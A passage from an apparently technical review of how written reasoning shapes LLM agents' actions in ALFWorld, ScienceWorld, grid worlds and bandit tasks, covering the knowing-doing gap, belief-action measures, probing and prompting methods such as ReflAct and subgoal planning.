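Kim and colleagues also describe a loop that the agent's thoughts helped to sustain. The agent has to put a clean soap bar on a countertop. It opens cabinet 1, picks up a soap bottle, realizes that this is the wrong object and puts it back. Then it writes that it will go to cabinet 1 again to check for a soap bar. It is already there, so the simulator returns "Nothing happens". In its next thought, the agent correctly infers that the command was invalid, but then proposes going to cabinet 1 again. It keeps doing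 this and fails the task.

Every thought in this loop sounds sensible. The thoughts mention the wrong object and the failed command, but never that the agent is at cabinet 1 or has already seen what is inside. Each new thought also adds another mention of cabinet 1 to the transcript, which probably makes the same command more likely next time. When the researchers replaced the faulty thought with a statement of where the agent was, what it was holding and what it still needed, the agent went to cabinet 2 and eventually succeeded.

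### Selective thinking in 2026

Most current agents produce some reasoning by default, so recent studies tend to test how much of it can be removed. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B in ScienceWorld and WebShop. They deleted every thought after a chosen step, kept the commands and observations, and had the model generate each later command four times. Some thoughts supported only the next command, but in other places the model could still reproduce the original commands several steps after its last remaining thought.

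The test doesn't show whether an old thought is still guiding the agent, because the transcript also contains the agent's earlier commands. After `take apple` and `go to microwave`, a model could predict the next command without any thoughts. Testing a version with every thought removed, including the first, would help separate the effect of the thoughts from that of the commands.

Cheng and colleagues then trained the model to skip a thought if removing it barely lowered the probability of the current and later commands. The trained agent completed 73.3% of its ScienceWorld tasks, about as many as with standard training, and used 32.3% fewer reasoning tokens. Across models, too, writing more does not reliably go with more success. GPT-5.5 completed 69.9% of the tasks with an average of 793 reasoning tokens per attempt, while the untrained Qwen3.5-9B used 2,210 and completed 18.5%.

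In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose among four depths of thought at each step. At the shallowest level it responds immediately, and at the deepest it simulates the consequences of several commands. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the agent toward the deepest level at every step. Their training method rewarded whichever level made the command from a successful run most probable. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 82.3% success across ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, 14 percentage points higher than with ordinary training, and used 62% fewer tokens. The two methods also differ in how they assign credit to individual steps, so thinking less may not be what raised the success rate.

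Other researchers leave the decision to the prompt or to a separate program. The ALFWorld prompt in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) lets the agent give a command with or without a thought, and advises it to think only when necessary. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on mathematics problems to predict when more reasoning would stop being useful. They used it to cut short the reasoning of an OLMo-3-7B agent in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. It balanced success against computation at least about as well as controllers trained directly to decide when to stop.

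### Which claims hold for newer models

None of these 2026 experiments tests a frontier model on the 134 ALFWorld tasks both with and without written thoughts. The closest comparison is from TALES, where thinking mode barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results in ALFWorld and slightly raised its ScienceWorld score. The benefit may be small because a capable model already knows how to do simple household tasks, such as heating an apple in a microwave.

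The benefit of thinking can be much larger in less familiar settings. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of agents that have different information and limited ways to communicate. Teams using Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking and 59.7% with no limit. Limited thinking made teams more likely to act before time ran out, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that, in visual tasks, thinking improved perception and planning for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 but reduced their success at navigation and precise alignment.

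Verma and colleagues claimed that thoughts needn't alternate with commands, and this has held up well for ALFWorld. A plan at the start worked as well for GPT-4o as it had for older models. In ScienceWorld, agents learned to skip thoughts, which suggests that many thoughts are unnecessary in longer tasks too. Verma and colleagues also claimed that the content of thoughts hardly matters, but results with Opus contradicted this in 2024, and the results of swapping thoughts contradict it more directly.

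Their main conclusion, that success depends on exemplars that closely match the task, doesn't hold for newer models either. In TALES, o3 and GPT-4.1 completed more than 80% of their ALFWorld attempts without exemplars, so they can't have copied solutions from the prompt. This success is not yet evidence of planning, though, because the models may have relied on routines from training. ALFWorld and many solutions to its tasks have been public for years.

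In future comparisons, researchers will also need to check that the agent without thoughts isn't writing any. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) examines whether Qwen3 models write out inferences before their answers even with thinking mode off. If an agent does this in ALFWorld, comparing it with a thinking agent would underestimate how much written reasoning helps.

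## What links an agent's beliefs, its reasoning and its next action

An agent that acts badly may have misread its situation, or it may have read it correctly and chosen badly. In ALFWorld the two are hard to tell apart, because much of the room is hidden and several commands may be reasonable at once. Researchers have therefore studied the problem in settings where they know the true state and the best action. The experiments below mostly use grid worlds, a small file system and simple choice tasks rather than households. Most also use small open models, because researchers can inspect their internal activity.

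### Correct calculations, greedy choices

In the simplest of these tasks, which has no objects to carry or rooms to remember, the agent chooses among a row of buttons. Each button gives a random reward that varies around its own fixed average, and the agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It has to try enough buttons to find a good one, but each press of a poor button leaves one fewer for a better one.

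In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. When the models had ten buttons and wrote out their reasoning, the smallest tried 40% of the buttons and the other two tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. They did most of their exploring in the first ten presses, then kept returning to whichever button had given the best rewards so far. The smallest and largest models explored no further when they had 100 presses.

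The smallest model also had a frequency bias. When the researchers took short histories of random presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times, the model next chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another button in the history had given a higher reward. The largest model did this only 14% of the time, but it remained greedy. A similar bias could help explain why household agents repeat failed commands.

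To separate knowing from doing, Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to calculate a score for each button before pressing one. The score comes from a standard method called the upper confidence bound:

$$\text{score}_t(a) = \bar r_t(a) + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}.$$

Here $\bar r_t(a)$ is the average reward from button $a$ so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for buttons the agent has rarely pressed and infinite for those it has never pressed. The agent should press the button with the highest score. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it ranked the right button first. They called a press greedy if the agent chose the best of the buttons it had already tried when another button had a higher score.

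| Calculation | Greedy press | Best press | Other press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

These are shares of all presses. The top row adds up to about 90%, though the paper's text gives 87%. After a correct calculation, the model pressed the best button only 24% of the time and made a greedy press 64% of the time, a mismatch called the knowing-doing gap.

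By these definitions, a greedy press can only happen while at least one button is untried, because only then can the best tried button fall short of the highest score. The model could then get the top score right just by noticing an untried button, without doing the arithmetic. The 87% figure therefore overstates how much the model had to know. But this also makes its failure to act harder to excuse, and that failure persisted when the researchers added hints that buttons with infinite scores were always better.

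Smaller models may fail earlier, in the reasoning itself. *PaperGuide* (2026) describes a similar test with three buttons, in which Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps. When it did, it acted on that reasoning 41.6% of the time, not much better than the one-in-three rate expected from choosing at random.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. After this training, the share of the ten buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the model chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. It still strongly favored that button in more repetitive histories. A bonus reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%. These results show less greedy behavior,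 but they don't measure the knowing-doing gap directly, because the table above comes from the largest model.

With this training, a model that did not write out its reasoning barely matched an untrained model that could reason. Yet a model trained to imitate the upper-confidence-bound method performed about as well as the method itself, whether or not the demonstrations included reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model discover a better policy, but a model that had learned one from examples could follow it without written reasoning.

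### A coarse map in the activations

In the button task, researchers can read the model's beliefs because the model writes them down. To look for information that a model hasn't written, they use a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a fact, such as whether the agent has a key, from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). If the probe succeeds in situations it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that fact, though the model may not use it.

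Arghal and colleagues probed gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while it navigated square grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The agent moved one cell at a time and saw the whole grid as text, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything.

The agent's moves were first compared with the shortest paths found by A*, a classical search algorithm. Every move was optimal in grids without obstacles, but 66.6% were optimal in mazes. Accuracy also fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a particular layout.

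The agent also handled subgoals well. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal in every run. But it also tended to go for keys that were useless. In grids with a key and no door, 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The agent seems to have learned to associate keys with progress, though its behavior otherwise follows the goal.

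The probes recovered a rough map of the grid. The better type of probe identified roughly 70% of cells correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids. It was much worse at finding walls. Such a map would be enough for moving in roughly the right direction, but not for finding a way through mazes, which is also where the agent performed worst.

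To test whether the agent acted on the map, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these moves must have matched by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open area. About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal in the real grid, more than on the decoded map, so the agent must have used details that the probe missed.

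After the agent reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing its surroundings to representing its next action. However, the probes read only a few tokens, so spatial information could still have been available elsewhere in the text.

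### Measuring the belief-action gap

Several of the same researchers then tried to measure how well an agent's actions fit its beliefs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,194 decisions made by gpt-oss-20b in one 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door.

Their measure requires estimates of the agent's beliefs and goals. To estimate its beliefs, they combined probes for the agent's position, the key and the door into a probability $q(s)$ for each possible state $s$. To estimate its goals, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that would explain an agent's choices. This gave each state a value $g(s)$, chosen so that the agent's moves tended to lead to states with higher values than the alternatives.

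If the agent takes action $a$, and $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows, the belief-action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\, g(T(s,a')) \;-\; \sum_s q(s)\, g(T(s,a)).$$

The gap is the expected value of the best single action, given the agent's uncertainty about its state, minus the expected value of the action it took. The gap is zero if the agent does what its belief and values favor, even if the belief is wrong.

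A second quantity, $I$, measures how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before it chose. In an example from Okcu and colleagues, the agent could be in any of nine cells. It moves right, for an expected value of 2.47, but moving up would be worth 3.95, so the belief-action gap is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48. If the agent knew which cell it was in, it could choose the best move for that cell and expect 5.34, so $I$ is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39.

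The researchers calculated both quantities twice, once for a move they forced the model to choose immediately and once for the move it chose after reasoning.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss, $R + I$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

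The gap fell by 43%, so on this measure reasoning made the agent's actions fit its belief better, even though the decoded belief became less certain. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the uncertainty rose from the equivalent of between four and five equally likely states to eight.

The size of the improvement is doubtful because the inferred values predict the agent's moves poorly. On new states, they predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The gap measures how far the agent departs from the action those values favor, so values that fit better will usually produce a smaller gap. Part of the decrease may therefore reflect a better estimate of the agent's values. The beliefs are also rough, since the position probe found the exact cell only 13.1% of the time after reasoning, even though the prompt shows the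 agent's position.

A measure based on known payoffs avoids the first problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares what a model earned in games with what it could have earned by responding optimally to its own beliefs about its opponent. It finds a gap whether the researchers decode those beliefs from the model's activations or ask the model to state them.

Okcu and colleagues also found a more direct example in three decisions where the agent walked into a wall. When they asked the model in a separate query whether that direction was blocked, it answered correctly. Because the query was separate, the model may not have worked this out when it chose the move. Three cases are also too few to tell how common the problem is.

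### When the choice settles

The before-and-after comparison doesn't show when the model settled on a move. To find out, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions, forced it to choose a move each time, and recorded the probability of all four moves.

The model gave the move it would eventually make an average probability of 35% in the first tenth of its reasoning, rising to 92% by the last quarter. The commitment point, defined as the earliest point after which the model's favorite move never changed, came at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes. Where the model also wrote a clear conclusion, its forced answer had almost always settled before that conclusion, by a median of 523 tokens.

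While the model was still reasoning, nobody could tell whether it had settled on a move. Even when one move had a probability above 90%, there was an 8.9% chance that the favorite would change later. The model also settled later in longer thoughts. In the longest quarter of thoughts, the median settling point was 60% of the way through, compared with 32% in the shortest quarter.

The model's changes of favorite move rarely came from correcting a mistake about its surroundings. At each point, the researchers asked the model six questions: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Across 682 changes of favorite, an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

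The agent may not have had everything it needed in those 66 cases. It could answer all six questions correctly without knowing which corridor leads to the key, so the questions can't distinguish a failure to work out the route from a failure to act on it.

### Transplanted reasoning and edited activations

To test whether the reasoning affects the choice, Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the reasoning from another in which the agent had made a different move, and forced the model to answer. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that matched the added reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much reasoning they added. It gave the move that matched the grid in the prompt 13% to 17%.

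That is surprisingly high for the shortest transplants, which contained only about a tenth of the original reasoning. In the other experiment, the model gave its eventual move a probability of only 35% at that stage, so the transplanted reasoning may have come from easier decisions.

A single sentence could also change the model's choice. The researchers inserted a remark that the model should double-check and that its second-favorite move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the favorite in only 9.6% of cases. The test was demanding because the model had to answer immediately after reading the false claim. With more reasoning, it might have noticed the mistake.

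Editing the activations had much less effect. A probe could predict fairly well how decisive the model was from the activations at the last twelve tokens of reasoning. But when the researchers adjusted those activations to favor a particular move, the model chose it in 3.6% of cases, the same as after a random adjustment of equal size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Arghal and colleagues had similar difficulty. Their edits changed the agent's moves only when they altered every layer of the network at once, and only at certain tokens.

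A likely reason is that changing the model's activity at the last few tokens leaves most of the original information intact. The model can still use the grid and hundreds of earlier words of reasoning when it chooses a move. Transplanting the reasoning changes all those words at once.

### Locked files and outdated notes

The grid changed only when the agent moved, and the agent saw a fresh copy at every step. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) introduces a task in which the agent has to update its beliefs from a transcript.

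The agent works in a small file system with three log files and a report, any of which may be locked. It has eight turns to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file, and the report must be locked at the end. At the start, it sees which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The whole history stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out the current state by counting the flips, or it can use a turn to check.

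The researchers compared agents that reasoned before giving a command with agents that gave only the command. They also varied how much of the agent's earlier writing stayed in the prompt. The violation rate below is the share of attempts to move or delete files that targeted a locked file.

| Reasoning before each command | Earlier writing kept | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8% | 15.2% |
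| Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands and short notes | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Yes | Everything, including reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Reasoning before each command accounted for most of the drop in violations, even when the program deleted that reasoning before the next turn. Qwen3-8B also completed more episodes with reasoning (74% to 76%) than without it (44%), so it wasn't simply avoiding violations by avoiding the task. Keeping the old reasoning helped more in episodes of sixteen turns, where it reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

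Old notes can also do harm. Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points per model where the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then added or kept an announcement that the lock had flipped. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 10 cases when it saw only its old commands and in 31 when it also saw its notes. New reasoning reduced the 31 to 21. In all 21, the file's lock had also flipped earlier in the episode, and the model concluded that the file was now unlocked. In a later run, numbering the announcements reduced these errors from 26 to 13, so the model had probably been confusing one flip with another.

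Keeping track of flips is only part of the problem. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were at files whose last stated status was "locked", with no flip since. The prompt contained the information needed to avoid these violations, and in other saved histories the model could report the status of such files almost perfectly.

To find out what the reasoning contributed, the researchers took 400 saved histories and inserted different text before Qwen3-8B's next command.

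| Text before the command | Violations / attempts | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 / 43 | 49% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 / 58 | 47% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 / 28 | 82% |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 / 101 | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 | 6% |

The dots gave the model more tokens to process but didn't help, so the content of the reasoning must matter. An accurate table wasn't enough either. When given the table, the model stopped checking files and moved far more of them, including many the table listed as locked. The model's own reasoning also connected the state of each file to what the task allowed the model to do.

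In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When the model used the reasoning it had written for the locked version, it never moved the locked file. When it was given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 cases where the file was locked and 45 where it was unlocked, so the history made almost no difference when the reasoning stayed the same.

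The model's decisions depended more on the plan in the reasoning than on individual facts. When the researchers changed the statements about whether the file was locked but left the conclusions alone, the decision to move it changed in only one pair.

Qwen3-8B also followed swapped reasoning when the lock had changed state since the start. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B in that situation, because its own reasoning rarely led it to move the file even when the file was unlocked. So the evidence that reasoning controls the action after an update comes from one small model.

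### How a settled choice can still depend on the thought

Changing an agent's reasoning can still change its action because the choice usually settles halfway through the reasoning, not before it begins. With no reasoning, the model in the grid gave its eventual move a probability of only 34%, not much more than the 25% it would get if all four moves were equally likely. The first half of the reasoning therefore largely determined the choice.

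The second half of the model's reasoning usually didn't change its choice, but it could have. The commitment point describes what happens when nobody interferes with the reasoning. The choice may stay the same because the rest of the reasoning supports it, and a sentence that contradicts it can still change it, as the inserted remarks did.

This also limits what an observer can learn by reading the thought. The thought influences the action, so it isn't just an explanation added afterwards. But the model has often favored that action for hundreds of tokens before it writes its conclusion, and some of the reasoning may only support a choice it would have made anyway. The thought's influence also doesn't prove that the agent is planning, since an agent can write a thought out of habit.

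### Newer models and household tasks

Larger models can have the same problem, though reasoning often reduces it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) includes tasks that always require an external tool. On these tasks, the standard version of Qwen3-235B knew it needed the tool but didn't use it more often than it used the tool without knowing it was needed, by 42.6 percentage points. The difference was 2.0 points for the version that reasons first. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also finds that most mistakes about when to use tools occur between recognizing the need and acting on it.

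In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested four newer models as managers of an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from noisy weekly reports. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Their skill scores nevertheless ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. On this scale, 0 is the score of a simple ordering rule that ignores the warning signs, and 1 is the score of a program that updates its beliefs by exact probability calculations. Two of the four models did worse than the simple rule.

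Those two models ran out of stock less often than the others in the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem. They seem to have lost money by paying too much for protection, so an agent can overreact to a correct belief. The comparison program knew the exact probabilities behind each problem, while the models had only a description in words, so some of the shortfall may come from not knowing how long a problem would last.

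In households, the clearest parallel is that an agent's written thoughts influence its actions. Replacing a thought changed an ALFWorld agent's next command in the apple task, and *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a larger test. The researchers gave a model 400 choices between two ALFWorld actions and inserted a plausible argument for the wrong one. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time, but only 28.25% of the time after it was trained to judge which of two actions was better. The trained model chose correctly 86.5% of the time with its own reasoning and 80.75% without any, so on these familiar tasks it could usually choose well without writing a thought.

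The button task also resembles household search. An agent that keeps pressing the best button it has tried makes much the same mistake as one that puts a pillow on the first table it finds. Either agent would have to give up a reasonable option to look for a better one. A household agent may know about unopened rooms and still not visit them, so reminding it of them might not be enough.

The results on outdated notes probably matter more in ScienceWorld than in ALFWorld, because ScienceWorld changes even when the agent does nothing. An agent that relies on an old note about a piece of ice could make the same mistake as the agent that moved a locked file.

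The maps and belief-action measurements are harder to apply to either environment because they come from one model that could see its whole grid. A household agent has to remember what was in a cupboard it opened twenty commands ago. None of these studies decoded such a memory from an ALFWorld agent and compared it with the agent's next command.

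## Stating the goal, the current state and the subgoals

Several prompting methods make an agent write down its goal or next subgoal and what it believes about its situation before it acts. They don't predict what alternative commands would do. The methods differ in what the agent writes, how often it updates the text, and whether anything checks it.

### ReflAct

Kim and colleagues based ReflAct on their analysis of ReAct's thoughts. They mainly changed one sentence of their ReAct prompt, the instruction for what the agent does before each command, from "think about the current condition and plan for your future actions" to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal".

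In one example comparing ReAct with ReflAct, an agent has to put a spray bottle on a toilet and has just found the bottle in a cabinet. With ReAct, the agent thinks that it now needs to take the bottle. With ReflAct, it mentions the cabinet and the bottle, then adds that finding the bottle "brings me closer to completing the task". The next command is the same in both cases.

The agent writes a new reflection at every step, and the only check on it is the simulator's next output, which can be enough. In one transcript, an agent writes that it needs to cool a lettuce before putting it down, then tries to cool it with the fridge while at a countertop. The simulator returns "Nothing happens". The agent writes that the command failed because it has to be at the fridge, goes there and cools the lettuce. So ReflAct agents still write about what to do next, even though the prompt no longer includes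 that instruction.

*SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) later reimplemented ReAct and ReflAct and tested them with three of the same four models. The table gives success rates with ReAct first, then ReflAct.

| Model | ALFWorld, original | ALFWorld, rerun | ScienceWorld, original | ScienceWorld, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 93.3% | 80.6% → 89.6% | 55.9% → 57.8% | 59.2% → 55.5% |
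| GPT-4o mini | 53.0% → 66.4% | 45.5% → 62.7% | 37.0% → 37.0% | 40.8% → 40.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1% → 60.5% | 29.9% → 35.8% | 27.5% → 33.2% | 18.5% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3% → 83.6% | not tested | 53.1% → 58.8% | not tested |

Kim and colleagues report an average relative gain of 36.4% over ReAct in ALFWorld, most of which comes from Llama 3.1 8B doubling its score. The average gain is 13.8 percentage points.

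The ALFWorld gains for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini held up in the rerun, but Llama's gain shrank from 42 tasks to 8. Jung and Jung stopped ALFWorld attempts after 30 steps, which may partly explain the smaller gain, though Llama's ReAct score was almost the same in both studies. In ScienceWorld, ReflAct did little for the GPT-4o models in either study.

To find out which part of the text helps, Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write only its state, only the goal, both, or both plus its next action. The agent did worse than ReAct when it wrote only the state or only the goal. When it wrote the state, the goal and its next action, it did better than ReAct in ALFWorld but not in ScienceWorld. ReflAct did better than all four variants, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from relating the state to the goal.

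Some of ReflAct's improvement over ReAct in ALFWorld may come from writing more often. In the prompt examples printed for ALFWorld, the ReAct agent writes a thought before three of its six commands, while the ReflAct agent writes a reflection before all six. In ScienceWorld, where the gains are much smaller, both examples have text before every command. The four variants probably also wrote at every step, which would count against this explanation.

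### Summaries and symbolic formats

An agent could also keep a short record of the state instead of the transcript. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested this in puzzles and grid games rather than households. They kept each model fixed and changed only how the prompt described the situation.

In one comparison, the agent saw either its recent history or a summary of at most 25 tokens, which the same model rewrote after every step. Summaries helped most models in Tower of Hanoi, where the agent moves three disks between pegs. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 0.66 to 1.00, where 1 means every disk reached the goal peg. In Messenger, a game about collecting and delivering a message while avoiding an enemy, DeepSeek-R1-14B improved from 0.53 to 1.00, but several models did worse because their summaries left out details such as distances. In a third environment, weaker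 models sometimes recorded that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, then stopped because they treated the task as done.

An agent can fail because its summary is bad or because it uses a good summary badly. To separate these causes, Wong and colleagues gave the agent the exact positions of the disks in Tower of Hanoi, taken from the simulator. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the history, 0.49 with its own summaries and 0.57 with the exact state. Its summaries had lost some information, but its main problem was using the information it had. The best move depends only on where the disks are now, and the agent had 30 moves to solve a puzzle that takes at least seven, yet even with the exact state it fell well short of a perfect score.

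Plain sentences were the most reliable format. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 in Tower of Hanoi when the prompt described the disks in words, 0.27 with a dictionary (labels paired with values, as in code) and 0.22 with a matrix. Some models misread the −1 that marked an empty place in the matrix as a disk. DeepSeek-R1-14B did somewhat better with the dictionary than with sentences, but the difference could be chance.

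Wong and colleagues also found that drawing a text map helped mainly because the model had to construct it. Similarly, performance fell when Kim and colleagues replaced the agent's thoughts with state descriptions from a separately trained model. Working out the state may help an agent in a way that reading it doesn't. This would also fit the file-system experiment, in which an accurate table of locks prevented far fewer violations than the model's own reasoning did.

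### Four subgoals at the start

Early in a long task, the final goal may be too distant to help the agent choose its next step. Jung and Jung therefore extended ReflAct with subgoals. Before the first command, one extra call to the model divides the task into exactly four subgoals. For a heating task in ALFWorld, these might be to find and obtain the object, heat it at the appliance, bring it to the target and place it there.

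At each step, the agent names the subgoal it is working on, writes a sentence about its progress and gives a command. The list of subgoals stays the same for the whole attempt, and only the agent judges when a subgoal is complete.

In ALFWorld, GPT-4o completed 90.3% of tasks with this method, one task more than with ReflAct in the same rerun. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 35.8% to 50.7%. In ScienceWorld, GPT-4o improved from 55.5% to 64.0% and Llama from 25.6% to 33.6%.

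Llama's gain on ScienceWorld was 17 more successes in 211 tasks. To see where it came from, Jung and Jung put the four subgoals in the prompt but still had the agent reflect on the final goal. This added four successes. Having it reflect on the current subgoal instead added the other 13. Each version ran only once, so the split between the two changes is uncertain.

A task to boil mercury illustrates the difference. The agents had similar plans that ended in heating, and both reached a blast furnace. The agent that reflected on the final goal repeated the same reflection for its last five turns, writing that the furnace was on but still closed. The other agent also struggled with the furnace, but kept naming the subgoal of boiling the mercury and trying different commands until one worked.

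Ten of Llama's 17 extra successes were in paint-mixing tasks. The ScienceWorld example in the agent's prompt also involves mixing paint, in that case green. When the agent had to make violet paint, it used the same eight types of command in the same order as the example, and only the colors and the mixing bowl were different. It teleported to the art studio, looked around, picked up two cups, poured out both, mixed the contents and focused on the result.

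The ReflAct agent failed the violet task after nine badly worded commands in a row. ReflAct's original example also makes green paint, but with clumsier commands, such as `pour cup containing blue paint in art studio in cup containing nothing`. If the rerun kept that example for ReflAct, part of the difference on paint tasks may come from having better commands to copy.

### When the plan leaves out a step

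The clearest failures were in melting and freezing. Llama earned partial credit in 14 of 18 such tasks but completed none. In one of them, melting caesium, it planned to find the caesium, focus on it, "take actions to increase the temperature", and focus on the melted result. The third subgoal restates the task without naming an operation. The agent found a blast furnace but wandered until it ran out of steps.

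Plans can also contain too many steps. Tasks about which animal lives longest require only two actions in a fixed order, but the planner still produced four subgoals. Llama completed 16 of these 30 tasks with subgoals and 20 with plain ReflAct.

Jung and Jung tried two remedies. In one, they searched for a better plan by generating several candidates for each subgoal and having the model score the partial plans. For all three models in both environments, this search led to fewer successes than the single call, although it took up to 42 calls. The model scored plans without information from the simulator and could rate a well-ordered plan highly even if the plan lacked the crucial operation.

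The other remedy was a new rule telling the planner that plans for changing a substance's state must include finding a heat or cold source and then applying it. GPT-4o's successes on these tasks rose from 20 to 26 out of 36, even though the agent itself was not given the rule, but Llama's fell from 8 to 6.

### Conditions that the agent has to meet

A fixed plan also has no protection against an agent that wrongly believes it has finished a subgoal. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, add a separate check. Their agent plans a sequence of conditions instead of actions, such as "the water has been heated to a boil". In ScienceWorld, the method works as follows:

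1. The model writes a list of conditions that leads from the present situation to the goal.
2. It proposes a command to make the next condition true, and the program runs it.
3. If the simulator accepts the command, another call to the model reads the result and counts how many of the next conditions now hold.
4. If at least one holds, the agent moves down the list by that number. Otherwise it tries another command, with its failed attempts in the prompt.
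5. After 30 failed attempts at the same condition, the model rewrites the rest of the list.

A bad command therefore uses up one attempt, and the plan changes only after repeated failure. The count in step 3 matters because one command can satisfy several conditions, which happened often in ScienceWorld.

With GPT-4, this agent averaged 59.2 out of 100 on ScienceWorld's 30 task types, compared with 47.9 for Plan-and-Act, the best earlier method in the comparison, and 36.4 for ReAct. Jeong and colleagues took these earlier scores from other papers, so the setups may differ. Their own agent had up to 500 steps and a list of reachable rooms. The call that checked its progress also received changes in the score, which provided evidence of progress beyond the text of the room.

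The paper reports an even larger lead over Plan-and-Act on long tasks, 50.4 to 34.8. But it states that its source for Plan-and-Act gives only an overall score, so it isn't clear where the 34.8 comes from.

Inaccurate checking was the main cause of the method's failures in ScienceWorld. Some of the inaccuracy is deliberate, so a condition marked as true may be only a guess. If a condition is that the agent knows where an object is, the checker may accept it as soon as the agent enters a new room, even if the object isn't in sight. Jeong and colleagues added this exception because agents otherwise got stuck when the object was inside a closed container.

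According to the paper, removing the check would lower the average score from 59.2 to 15.7. The researchers calculated this by multiplying the recorded scores by the share of steps in which the first attempt had passed the check, without running an agent that lacked it. The result suggests that first attempts often failed, but it doesn't measure how an unchecked agent would behave.

### Subgoals in a tree

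In *ReAcTree*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) let the agent create subgoals as it goes. At any point, it can give a command, write a thought, or split its current goal into parts. Each part goes to a new copy of the agent with its own short transcript. The agent also chooses how a program should combine the parts:

- **Sequence:** run them in order and stop if one fails.
- **Fallback:** run them in order until one succeeds.
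- **Parallel:** run all of them, then decide by majority whether the whole succeeded.

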